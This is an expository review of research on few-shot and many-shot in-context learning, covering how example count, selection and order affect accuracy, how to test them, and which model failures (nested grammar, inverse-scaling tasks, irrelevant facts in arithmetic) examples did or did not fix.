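Some of the largest gains come from classification with many labels. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, 2024) tested open models with about 7 billion weights on five datasets that had between 6 and 151 labels. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of one long-context version of Llama 2 by 36.8 points on average, and by 50.8 points on one dataset. The models could output only valid labels, so better formatting cannot explain the gains.

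Better coverage of the labels probably explains much of the gain in accuracy. One of the datasets sorts messages from bank customers into 77 kinds, and a prompt with ten examples has none for at least 67 of them. Two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, levelled off early on the dataset with 151 labels. Bertsch and colleagues did not restrict the output of these two models, and part of the models' gain came from producing fewer nonexistent labels.

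Zou and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 tasks, with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. As prompts grew longer, classification improved steadily and summarisation more slowly, while translation and reasoning showed no clear trend. Longer prompts helped with mathematics only if the examples included worked steps and the model was strong.

To find out why, they removed either the 10% of examples most similar to the question or the 10% least similar. Removing the similar examples hurt classification more, but in mathematics and summarisation it made little difference which 10% they removed. This suggests that models classify largely by finding similar cases in the prompt. Compatibly with this, Bertsch and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed when each example could draw only on nearby examples, while the test question could still draw on all of them.

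That is a reason for caution about using many examples to fix systematic failures. If the model uses a thousand examples as a lookup table, they will correct its answers to questions that resemble one of them but may do little for other questions, so they would only mask the failure.

### Peaks and declines

Bertsch and colleagues found that more examples almost never hurt. Several later studies disagree. Ou and colleagues report these scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights:

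| Task | 0 | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 0.203 | 0.541 | 0.780 | 0.768 | 0.667 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.169 | 0.484 | 0.488 | 0.542 | 0.550 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.456 | 0.305 | 0.450 | 0.581 | out of memory |
| Mathematics problems (MathQA) | 0.012 | 0.350 | 0.483 | 0.232 | out of memory |

QNLI, in the first row, has only two possible answers, so a score of 0.203 is far below chance. But Ou and colleagues required an exact match with the expected text, and many of the errors were probably answers in the wrong form. Eight examples raised the score to 0.541, about what random guessing would get. The gain that seems to reflect real competence came between 8 and 256 examples, and more than a third of that gain was lost by 1,024.

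*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that, for every model it covers, accuracy rose, peaked and then declined as examples were added, with a sharp drop beyond 900. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that 250 to 400 examples did no better than a few on mathematics and science questions, and caused more formatting errors. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B was the best of the models compared on MNLI with four random examples and the worst with 128. Performance on tasks with long, open-ended answers tended to keep improving over the same range.

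The type of task probably explains some of the disagreement. Three examples can cover all three labels in MNLI, so the hundredth example adds much less than it would on a task with 77 labels. The pattern is different again when the examples are worked solutions. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 worked solutions. Accuracy was unstable or fell in ordinary models, even one with 70 billion weights, but mostly improved in models trained to reason at length.

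Prompt length is the other likely cause. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which researchers who ran out of examples repeated the ones they had, which made the prompt longer without adding information. Performance generally began to decline once the prompt filled more than a quarter of the model's context window. In a similar test described in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), padding a prompt that already had good examples helped at first, but as the prompt grew, accuracy fell below what it was with no examples.

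An ordinary plot of accuracy against the number of examples mixes two effects. Each new example gives the model more evidence about the task but also lengthens the prompt, and accuracy falls when the harm from the extra length outweighs the benefit of the extra evidence.

### More information, or a better chance of a good example?

Even where accuracy keeps rising, the reason is disputed. Every example may add some information, or the gain may come mostly from a few examples, which a larger random set is more likely to include.

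Suppose that 5 of 100 available examples are very useful and the other 95 are useless. A random prompt then contains at least one useful example this often:

| Examples drawn | Chance of at least one useful example |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 50 | 97% |

Averaged over many draws, accuracy would rise smoothly with the number of examples, just as it would if information were accumulating. But accuracy would vary widely between individual prompts with the same number of examples.

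Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, tried to separate the two explanations by testing Gemini 1.5 Pro on three reasoning tasks. They first measured accuracy with many random subsets of the examples. They then fitted a statistical model to predict accuracy from the examples in each subset, and used it to estimate each example's contribution. Finally, they ranked the examples by estimated contribution and built prompts of increasing size, starting from either the top or the bottom of the ranking.

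The two series of prompts performed differently, so the number of examples was not all that mattered. On a task about geometric shapes, roughly the 10 best examples did at least as well as the 30 worst. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 of the best did nearly as well as all 42. In the other tasks, accuracy with the best examples peaked even earlier, and adding more lowered it.

More examples still helped when the examples were better. Wan and colleagues also had the model write new reasoning for every question in the original pool, using a selected subset as a guide, and then put the new solutions that reached the right answer in the prompt. Across 16 tasks, average accuracy was 79.6% with all of the model's original correct solutions, 82.1% with the selected subset, and 84.6% with the larger rewritten set.

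*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* gives evidence against careful selection of examples. It compares random choice with four methods. One picks examples similar to the question, one picks varied examples, and two pick examples by difficulty. With 64 examples in the prompt, these methods were significantly better than random choice in 18 of 216 comparisons across three models and 18 datasets. Chance alone could produce as many as 11 such results.

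The two findings are more compatible than they first appear, because those four methods choose examples by what they look like, whereas Wan and colleagues chose them by their measured effect on accuracy. Some examples can be far more useful than others even if no one can identify them by reading them. Choosing examples by measured results can also fail to improve accuracy. Schoch and Ji selected the examples with the best average results for one model and one dataset, and got steadier accuracy than with random examples, but lower accuracy whenever the prompt held more than one example.

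Choosing similar examples helps when the prompt is short and the task is classification. Bertsch and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on the bank messages by 51.5 points with one example but by only 4.9 with 1,500. For worked solutions, however, Chung and colleagues found that the most similar questions made worse examples than the least similar ones. They point out that two problems can look alike but need different methods.

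The Bayesian account implies that a systematic failure should be treated with examples that count against the wrong rule. None of these selection studies tested choosing examples this way.

### The order of the examples

Order affects full-sized language models as well as the small ones that Xie and colleagues trained. Soon after GPT-3, *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described two biases that researchers still commonly suspect: recency bias, a preference for labels near the end of the prompt, and majority-label bias, a preference for the label that appears most often in it. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2022), as summarised by Dwivedi and Soni, found that order alone could change accuracy by up to 30% in some models. Four examples have only 24 possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, which is too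 many to test.

Majority-label bias can make a failure look fixed when it isn't. Suppose someone tries to fix a model's errors on negated questions with five examples, all answered "no". A model with this bias will answer "no" more often to all questions. If most of the negated test questions also have the answer "no", the score will go up, even though the model still doesn't take the negation into account.

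Later work found that the order of examples matters less in classification prompts with many examples. In Bertsch and colleagues' tests, reshuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as reshuffling ten. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* reports average classification scores of 0.539, 0.534 and 0.539 for three ways of ordering 64 examples.

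But these results are for random or nearly random orders, and a systematic order can still lower accuracy substantially. When Bertsch and colleagues sorted 1,169 examples by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. People who copy examples from a spreadsheet may group them this way without thinking about it.

Worked solutions again show the opposite trend. When Chung and colleagues shuffled the same solutions into five random orders, accuracy varied more between orders as the number of solutions grew. They suggest that this happens because a random order jumps abruptly between topics and methods. To test this, they arranged the same 16 geometry solutions in two ways. GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% when each solution led gradually to the next and 72.7% when the sequence kept changing direction. With 128 solutions, the gap was less than a percentage point, which fits poorly with the idea that order matters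 more in longer prompts.

Some evidence suggests that newer models still have recency bias but have learned to cancel it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that shuffling twelve examples left the average result unchanged but changed the odds between two labels by a factor of more than 2.7 (one nat) on half of the individual prompts. Disabling 24 attention heads, the units that make up attention layers, made the model favor whichever label came last again.

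### How to test three, five and ten examples

To find out whether three, five or ten examples will correct a failure, developers usually write ten examples, try the first three, the first five and then all ten, and compare the scores. This gives only one score for each number of examples, and each score is very noisy.

The noise has two sources, which need different remedies. One is the choice of test questions. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or 2.5 points, so the 95% interval is about 5 points either way. With 1,000 questions, the interval is about 2 points either way.

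Testing on more questions does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of examples. Estimating that uncertainty requires several random draws of examples. If ten draws give accuracies with a standard deviation of 6 points, the 95% confidence interval for their average is 2.26 × 6 / √10, or about 4 points either way. A single draw gives no such interval, so a difference in accuracy between three examples and five may be due only to which two examples were added.

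*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, has a useful experimental design to copy. For each number of examples from 1 to 32, the researchers drew ten sets in advance and used the same sets for every question. They balanced the labels wherever possible, kept the instructions identical, and reported the standard deviation along with the average.

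Schoch and Ji also test each draw of examples in several orders and build the longer prompts by extending the shorter ones. A developer can then compare three examples with five within the same draw and order, so differences between draws cancel out.

If a task has two possible answers, three examples must split two to one and five must split three to two, so neither set can be balanced. The best a tester can do is give the extra example to "yes" in half of the draws and to "no" in the other half. If there are more labels than examples, every draw will omit some labels, and the omitted labels should vary between draws.

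A full version might use ten draws of examples, four orders of each draw, three example counts and 500 questions, for a total of 60,000 answers, plus 500 for the prompt without examples. That is feasible for a short classification task. If it is too many, reducing the number of questions is better than relying on a single draw.

Two precautions take almost no effort. The first is to count unreadable answers separately, or to compare label probabilities as Dikaios and colleagues did, so that a change in format isn't mistaken for a change in ability. The second is to choose the number of examples on one set of questions and report the score on another, because the best score among several settings is always partly due to luck. Dikaios and colleagues compared each model's best score with its zero-shot score on the same questions, so the gains they report are probably a little too large.

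The average over draws shows whether five examples tend to help, but a company that will send the same five with every request needs to know whether those five help in that order. It can use the draws to find a promising prompt and should then test that exact prompt on new questions, including some that the model answers correctly without examples.

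## Failures that examples removed or reduced

Several published failures of language models shrank substantially when researchers repeated the tests with examples in the prompt. The two best-documented cases are a test of nested grammar and the contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Examples nearly eliminated the failure in the grammar test. In the contest, they improved many trends but often left the scores near chance. The models in both cases are old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

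### A test of nested grammar

English verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the boy interrupts" and "the boys interrupt". Agreement is harder when one clause sits in the middle of another, a structure linguists call centre embedding. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", a reader has to remember "keys" while reading the clause about the man. The sentence has an inner agreement ("man" with "holds") and an outer one ("keys" with "are").

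*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2. It gave each model the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the singular and plural forms of the next verb, so badly formatted answers cannot explain the errors. When the inner subject stood right before its verb, as in "the man holds", the models made almost no errors on that verb. When three words ("near the cabinet") separated the two, the models got the verb wrong more than half the time in one condition. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) reported the same drop in accuracy in eight transformers.

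The hard condition, called PSP, has a plural noun, then a singular noun, then another plural noun. One such test sentence begins "The actors that the boy behind the daughters". The next word should be "interrupts", because its subject is "the boy". But "actors" and "daughters" are both plural, and "daughters" comes right before the verb. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun, or that tends to choose plural verbs, will choose "interrupt".

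People had done better than chance on this construction in an earlier experiment by Lakretz's group. The models therefore seemed to lack the human capacity for recursion, which here means handling a clause inside another of the same kind.

### Two or eight correct sentences

The human participants had completed 40 training trials with feedback after every answer, while the models had seen no examples. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) tried to make the comparison fairer by putting two or eight correct sentences, such as "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable," before each test sentence. His main model was Chinchilla, a base model from Google DeepMind with 70 billion weights.

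The sentences in the prompt shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test. The two-sentence prompts contained only the easy construction, in which the inner subject stands next to its verb. The eight-sentence prompts also had one or two sentences with the longer construction, but never in the PSP pattern. Lampinen wrote three prompts of each length and used 512 test sentences per condition. These are the error rates on the inner verb, with letters for the outer noun, the inner noun and the noun in the extra phrase:

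| Nouns | No examples | Two examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSP | 91.8% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| SSP | 72.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| PSS | 40.8% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| SSS | 25.3% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| SPS | 14.9% | 11.8% | 3.6% |
| PPS | 8.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| SPP | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| PPP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A figure caption in the paper lists every error rate with eight examples as below 10%, but the detailed results give 15.8% for PSP. That is still 76 percentage points lower than without examples, and most of the drop came from the first two example sentences. With either prompt, Chinchilla made fewer errors than the human participants in every condition. A model a tenth of its size also made fewer errors than the participants, with PSP error rates of 24.6% after two examples and 21.6% after eight.

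In the table, Chinchilla's error rate without examples averaged 57% when the right verb was singular and 6% when it was plural, which suggests that its wrong rule strongly favoured plural verbs. On the inner verb, eight examples cut the two averages to 9% and 1%. A prompt that merely pushed the model towards singular verbs would have moved the errors to the plural conditions, as in the invented negation case.

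For the outer verb, the average error rate fell from 27% without examples to 8% with eight, but in the PSP condition it rose from 3.7% to 21.3%. Chinchilla had probably been getting this plural verb right partly because it preferred plurals, and the examples weakened that preference. With two examples, the error rate in this condition was only 5.9%. The eight-sentence prompt removed many errors but also created some new ones, so it is not a repair in the strict sense.

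### How far the improvement reached

Lampinen also tested harder versions of the hard sentences. Adding another layer at the start, as in "The people whom the actors that the boy behind the daughters", raised the model's error rate with eight examples in the prompt from 15.8% to 38.7%. Adding two more plural phrases just before the verb, such as "by the bushes in the woods", raised it only to 19.5%. If the model had been matching verbs to the nearest noun, the extra plurals beside the verb should have caused more errors than a plural at the far end of the sentence. Lampinen infers that the model gives more weight to grammatical structure than to distance. The model still made many errors on the deeper sentences, though people had made even more on the shallower ones.

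The model can't have memorised the answers, because Lampinen found none of the test sentences in its web training data. A much looser search for the longer construction found 181 matches. He read 50 of them, and all 50 began with a singular noun, usually in a phrase like "The fact that". Only 43 of the 50 were actually nested, and at least 7 of those contained clear grammatical errors.

The choice of prompt affected error rates but not the overall result. With each of the three eight-sentence prompts, the model made fewer errors than the human participants in every condition. When Lampinen shuffled sentences among the three prompts, the new prompts were no longer balanced between singular and plural nouns, and error rates rose noticeably in the hard conditions. A prompt with one simple sentence and one easy nested sentence reduced PSP errors only to about the human level.

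Instructions without examples were less effective. Telling the model that it was in a language study and should use correct grammar changed little. Introducing the test sentence as one of Noam Chomsky's examples of difficult but correct English reduced errors in all conditions, though the model still did worse than chance on PSP.

### Did the examples only prime a structure?

People are more likely to use a sentence structure they have just encountered. Psychologists call this structural priming, and language models show a similar effect. The nested examples might therefore have made nested sentences easier for the model without improving its grammar in general.

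To test whether priming explained the improvement, Lampinen gradually replaced the nested examples with "successive" ones, where each verb comes before the next subject, as in "The magician says that the journalist is nice." Errors in the hard condition rose a little as he removed nested examples, but even with none left, they stayed well below both chance and the human rate. Priming therefore explains some, but not most, of the improvement.

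Lampinen concludes that the prompt mainly leads the model to expect correct sentences with several nouns and verbs. This fits the Bayesian account well, because web text includes careful prose, hurried forum posts and jokes in deliberately bad English, and a few correct sentences are evidence for careful prose. The Chomsky prompt partly worked even though it contained no solved sentences. Both results suggest that the prompts elicited an ability the model already had.

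If the model was simply unsure what kind of text it was reading, it could still have needed the prompt in only some conditions. Lampinen suggests that a constant preference for one answer could matter only when the evidence from grammar is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's preference adds 1 to the log odds of a plural verb. If the grammar of an easy sentence adds 3 to the log odds of the singular, the singular wins by 2. If the grammar of a hard sentence adds only 0.5, the plural wins by 0.5. Examples that raised the grammar's contribution from 0.5 to 1.5 would correct the answer without changing the preference.

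### Whether the comparison with people was fair

Lampinen argues more broadly that when a model fails a test without examples, it may lack the ability or may not have identified the task, and that only a test with preparation comparable to what human participants receive can show which. People in an experiment know they are in one, get instructions and practice, and usually try to answer correctly. A base model given only a sentence has little indication of what kind of text to continue. Testing it this way, he writes, is like shouting a question at a stranger in the street.

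He also reanalysed the human data. The first time participants encountered a PSP sentence after their training, they missed the error in the inner verb 53.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Their above-chance average may therefore have depended on practice during the experiment. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only 55 participants, each encountered the construction five times, and their improvement over those encounters was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

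The comparison is still inexact. The participants looked for errors in Italian and could wait until the end of the sentence to respond, whereas the model had to choose the next word in English immediately. The model was also trained on far more text than any person has read, so the result does not show that a transformer could learn this grammar from the amount of language a person encounters.

The argument counts against the claim that transformers cannot process nested clauses, since one did so after two easy example sentences. But someone who uses the model without examples still faces the original failure. Lampinen also warns against expecting the same result everywhere. In later work on whether models apply the properties of a category to its members, a few examples helped, but the benefit depended on the model and on whether a simpler heuristic would give a different answer.

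### GPT-4 and deeper nesting

Choosing the right verb form doesn't require a model to know who did what to whom. Hardt (2025), in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, tested this directly with sentences such as "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy." The question "Who saw who?" has the answer "the driver saw the student". This sentence has two levels of embedding, and Hardt went up to four. He asked either about the innermost verb or about the next one out ("Who hit who?"), with 200 sentences per setting. GPT-4 had these accuracies:

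| Question | Examples | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost verb | 0 | 50.0% | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| Innermost verb | 5 | 100% | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| Next verb out | 0 | 16.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Next verb out | 5 | 90.5% | 98.0% | 41.0% |
| Next verb out | 25 | 99.5% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Next verb out | 30 | 99.5% | 100% | 69.0% |

Hardt counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected text exactly, so bad formatting could explain the low scores on prompts without examples. But he also read ten wrong answers from each of several settings. In the setting with the innermost verb and no examples, nearly all of them had the right subject and the wrong object, which is not a formatting error.

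The same five examples made Llama 3 70B worse at every depth. At four levels, its accuracy on the innermost verb fell from 45.5% to 9.5%. Even GPT-4 sometimes needed more than five examples. When Hardt asked it to tell correct sentences from ones with a missing verb, it scored at or below chance with no examples and with five. With ten, its accuracy was 83.5% at two levels, 66.5% at three and 59.0% at four.

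These results are weaker evidence of repair than Lampinen's because the examples always had the same number of levels as the test sentence. A model could learn the position of the answer without understanding the sentence. For the innermost verb, the subject is always the nearest noun to its left and the object is the noun before that. Hardt asked about the next verb out to make this shortcut harder. In another test, he varied the length of the noun phrases ("the happy teacher") so that counting words would fail, though counting nouns would still have worked. In that test, GPT-4's accuracy at four levels was 26.0% with five examples and 63.5% with fifteen. A better check would mix depths and questions, so that the examples often differed from the test sentence.

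Hardt considers the objection that GPT-4 was just learning the task from its examples. He replies that a model may know the grammar and still need examples to understand what the question requires. This is plausible for the innermost verb, where five examples were enough. It is less convincing for the harder question at four levels, where accuracy was still only 43.5% with 20 examples, because such slow improvement looks more like learning a rule than recognising one.

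Another possibility is that models guess from meaning. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) point out in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* that Hardt did not investigate this. His sentences combine people and everyday verbs at random, so meaning would have helped very little, but they don't show what a model does when meaning and grammar conflict. Madhusudan and her co-authors built pairs of sentences with identical grammar, one plausible and one absurd, such as one in which a waiter delivers mail after a mailman seats him.

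Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all tested without extended reasoning, scored about 80% at one level of embedding but only between 24% and 52% at six. They did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences at one and two levels. From three levels on they did better on the plausible ones, and by six the average gap was more than nine points. So models much newer than Chinchilla still relied partly on meaning when the grammar became difficult. Examples that are all plausible would do little to reduce this reliance, because meaning and grammar would usually lead to the same answer.

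### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest run by McKenzie and colleagues, covers a much wider range of failures. It received 99 submissions and gave awards to 11 tasks. The organisers attribute the failures on four of the 11 to distractor tasks.

One of the four consists of 300 ordinary multiple-choice questions with "not" added after "is", which reverses the right answer, as in the question about what a beagle is not. The real task is to answer the negated question, and the distractor task is to answer it as if the "not" were absent. The distractor-task hypothesis predicts that as models get larger, accuracy falls from chance level to below chance, then recovers once the largest models can do the real task. The resulting curve is called U-shaped.

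A simple formula shows how the stages affect the score. Suppose a model does the real task on a share t of the questions, does the distractor on a share d, and guesses on the rest. If it never makes other mistakes, then with two options:

```
accuracy = t + (1 − t − d) / 2 = 1/2 + (t − d) / 2
```

A small model that guesses on every question scores 50%. A larger one that does the right task on 10% of the questions, does the wrong task on 60%, and guesses on the rest scores 25%. If examples then change those shares to 40% and 40%, the score returns to 50%, although the model is still doing the wrong task on 40% of the questions. A return to chance can therefore look the same as guessing.

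### One example in PaLM

The contest's largest model had 280 billion weights. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* repeated the tests on PaLM, a series of Google models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, the largest of which used about five times as much computation in training as any model in the contest. Six tasks became U-shaped once the largest PaLM was included, and one improved steadily with size. Four still got worse:

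- Pattern Match Suppression asks the model to continue an alternating series such as A, B, A, B but to end it unexpectedly.
- Into the Unknown asks which of two new facts would help to answer a question, where one of them only repeats what the model already knows.
- Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, for example by setting π to 462, and asks for its first digit.
- Prompt Injection asks the model to repeat or capitalise text that contains an instruction, without obeying that instruction.

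The researchers then added one solved example, drawn at random for each test question. The curve for Redefine became flat and the other three became U-shaped. The first three rows below give accuracy, and the last gives loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the right continuation, so lower is better.

| Task | 1B, no example | 540B, no example | 1B, one example | 540B, one example |
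|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4% | 36.7% | 49.3% | 47.9% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 44.1% | 64.8% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The largest model improved on all four tasks but solved none of them. It was still at about chance on Into the Unknown, which has two options, and was wrong three times out of four on Pattern Match Suppression. On Prompt Injection, it still did worse than a model with a small fraction of its weights. According to the paper, a U-shaped curve does not mean that a task is solved. It means only that the largest model does better than the medium-sized ones, which may have done very badly.

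The result for Pattern Match Suppression also depended on varying the example. In a second run, every test question came with the same handwritten example. The largest model then scored 0.2% on this task instead of 24.4%, and accuracy again fell as model size increased. The handwritten example may have been a poor one. But a company that adds one example to its prompt will normally use the same one each time, so the second run is closer to normal use.

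One random example raised the largest PaLM's score on four of the seven other tasks and lowered it on three. On the negated questions, the score rose from 40.0% to 52.7%, but with 300 questions, 52.7% is not distinguishable from chance. On Modus Tollens, a test of logical inference where every answer is "Yes", the score fell from 76.0% to 50.5%. This drop is strange because the example's answer must also have been "Yes", so a model that just copied it would have done better.

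Adding worked reasoning to the example often helped far more than the example alone. In this method, called chain-of-thought prompting, the example shows the intermediate steps and the model writes its own before answering. Compared with the same handwritten example without the reasoning, it raised the largest model's score from 61.7% to 89.0% on the negated questions, from 47.5% to 83.4% on Into the Unknown, and from 0.2% to 52.2% on Pattern Match Suppression. But it lowered the score from 72.8% to 32.5% on Sig Figs, which tests rounding to significant digits. The scoring method also changed, from comparing probabilities to reading an answer from the model's text, so some of these differences may not be due to the reasoning.

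### Up to 72 examples

McKenzie and colleagues had also run the tasks with varying numbers of examples, from none up to 72 or as many as the prompt could hold. They used three series of base models (Google DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and one from Anthropic). More examples improved the trend on most tasks, including Pattern Match Suppression, Prompt Injection, Repetitive Algebra and Modus Tollens. In Repetitive Algebra, nine solved problems have the same answer as the test question, but the last solved problem has a different answer, which some models copied.

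In other cases the examples raised accuracy at every model size, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones over at least part of the range. This happened with Hindsight Neglect and Memo Trap in the Anthropic models and with Redefine in Gopher. Memo Trap asks for a famous saying with a new ending, such as "absence makes the heart grow heavy", and models tend to give the usual ending. Someone using one particular model would still benefit from the examples, but they did not remove whatever made the larger models more prone to the error.

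Examples worsened performance on Sig Figs in all three series, and on the negated questions in the larger Anthropic models. The Sig Figs result is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the Bayesian account, because every solved example is evidence against rounding to decimal places. One possible explanation is that the examples showed that the task was about rounding, and models that could not round to significant digits rounded to decimal places instead. In the formula, d would rise and guessing would fall, while t stayed near zero. The largest PaLM improved on this task with one example, from 59.9% to 74.2%, which fits this explanation if it was the only one of these models that could round to significant digits.

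Results differed again on Resisting Correction, where the task is to repeat a sentence without fixing its typing errors. All three series improved as the number of examples grew, then got worse at the two largest numbers. McKenzie and colleagues call this result unexpected. The length of the prompts may have caused the decline, as it probably did on other tasks. Someone who tried only a few examples would have seen the improvement and could easily have assumed that more examples would help further.

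Newer models did well on some of these tasks without such help. GPT-4 was close to perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra but scored below chance on Memo Trap. Scale and further training therefore removed some, but not all, of the failures that examples had only reduced.

### Explaining a model's own errors

A solved example shows the right answer but does not say what the model usually gets wrong. Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, describe a method that puts this information in the prompt. It works in four steps:

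1. The model answers a set of training questions with written reasoning, and a program groups its wrong answers by how similar they look in the model's internal activations. The error nearest the centre of each group represents that group.
2. A person writes an explanation of each representative error and revises it until the model corrects its answer after reading it. If several attempts fail, the person moves on to another error from the group.
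3. A second model, GPT-4o mini, condenses the explanations into 50 candidate summaries.
4. The program picks one summary and adds it to the prompt for every new question.

To choose the summary, the program measures how each explanation changes the model's internal state, and looks for the summary that changes it in the most similar way:

```
score of a summary = sum over errors of  wᵢ × cos(Δ explanationᵢ, Δ summaryᵢ)
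```

Each Δ is the change in the model's final-layer activations when the text is added to the question and the wrong answer. The cosine is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction. The weight wᵢ is the share of errors in the group, so common mistakes count for more.

In one training question, a park has 88 dogs, 12 of them are running, "half of them" are playing with toys and a fourth are barking. The model took half of the 12. Given a human explanation that "them" refers to all 88 dogs, it gave the expected answer. Between 4 and 11 such explanations were enough for each model and benchmark, and the summaries added an average of 162 tokens to the prompt.

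Avsian and colleagues tested 11 models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They compared the method with asking the model to reason step by step and with retrieval, which puts the most similar correctly solved training question in the prompt. Retrieval is therefore a one-shot prompt with a different example for each question. These are the average gains over step-by-step reasoning, in percentage points:

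| Benchmark | Retrieved example | FLEx summary |
|---|---|---|
| CounterBench (what would have happened if) | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| ReasonIF (following rules while reasoning) | 8.1 | 11.8 |

The largest proportional improvement was on ReasonIF, where Qwen 32B's score rose from 78.3% to 96.3%, an 83% reduction in errors. This benchmark imposes rules such as writing all reasoning in capital letters. Models tend to break these rules in the same few ways, so a short reminder can cover most cases. Errors in school mathematics are probably more varied, and a single solved example did better there on average.

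Accuracy depended on the details of the method. When GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations and nobody checked that they worked, average accuracy across the three benchmarks fell by 3.8 points. Putting the human explanations in the prompt without summarising them lowered it by 2.0 points. Summarising correct solutions instead of explanations lowered it by 0.7 points. The retrieved examples did help, and in that last test the model saw only a summary of the solutions, so the result doesn't show that solved examples are useless.

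Avsian and colleagues also tested the summaries on CLadder, a benchmark of similar causal reasoning. A summary of Qwen 7B's errors on CounterBench raised that model's accuracy by 8.1 points on CounterBench but only 1.5 on CLadder. Summaries of ten other models' errors raised Qwen 7B's CLadder score by between 0.1 and 2.4 points. Some of what the summaries conveyed therefore applied beyond CounterBench, but most of the gain did not carry over.

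## Failures that examples did not remove

Some failures remain almost unchanged when the prompt includes solved examples. Models use irrelevant facts when they solve arithmetic problems, and they often answer a question containing "not" as if the word were absent. Researchers have studied both faults since at least 2022 or 2023, and both were still present in models tested in 2026. Adding examples produced little or no improvement in most experiments that tried it.

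### The kiwi problem

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on school arithmetic. It turned each of 100 word problems from GSM8K into a template with changeable names and numbers. A version called GSM-NoOp added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The question is how many kiwis he has. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

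Another problem lists today's prices and mentions that they were 10% lower last year. The reasoning model o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Mirzadeh and colleagues think models tend to turn statements into operations without understanding them, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount.

The drop in accuracy was large for every model here:

| Model | Ordinary problems | With an irrelevant statement |
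|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

(The paper lists identical scores for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, so at least one of the two entries is probably a copying error.)

Every prompt contained eight GSM8K problems with worked solutions, but these did not prevent the error. That isn't surprising if every number in the problems mattered, because the examples were then consistent with both the intended rule and the rule "use every number".

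Some of the problems are less clear than the one about kiwis. In one, the task is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. The expected answer is $60, ignoring the donation, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might also wonder why the donation is mentioned, so part of the measured drop may come from the wording.

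### Two other sets of eight examples

Mirzadeh and colleagues then tested two replacements for the eight ordinary examples. The first was a set of eight variants of the test question itself, with different numbers and no irrelevant statement. For the kiwi problem, the prompt would contain eight solved versions of Oliver's harvest, and the model would only have to repeat the steps with new numbers. Accuracy still stayed within a standard deviation of the earlier score.

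Some models were exceptions and improved a great deal, even though they were much weaker on ordinary problems. The paper calls this notable but doesn't explain it. Perhaps these models copied the steps in the examples more literally, which is a good strategy when the only new thing in the question is something to ignore.

In the other condition, the eight examples came from different GSM-NoOp problems, so each contained an irrelevant statement and a correct answer that ignored it. On the Bayesian account, these are much better examples, because a model that uses every number would get them wrong. But Llama 3 8B's accuracy did not change, and Phi-3's fell slightly.

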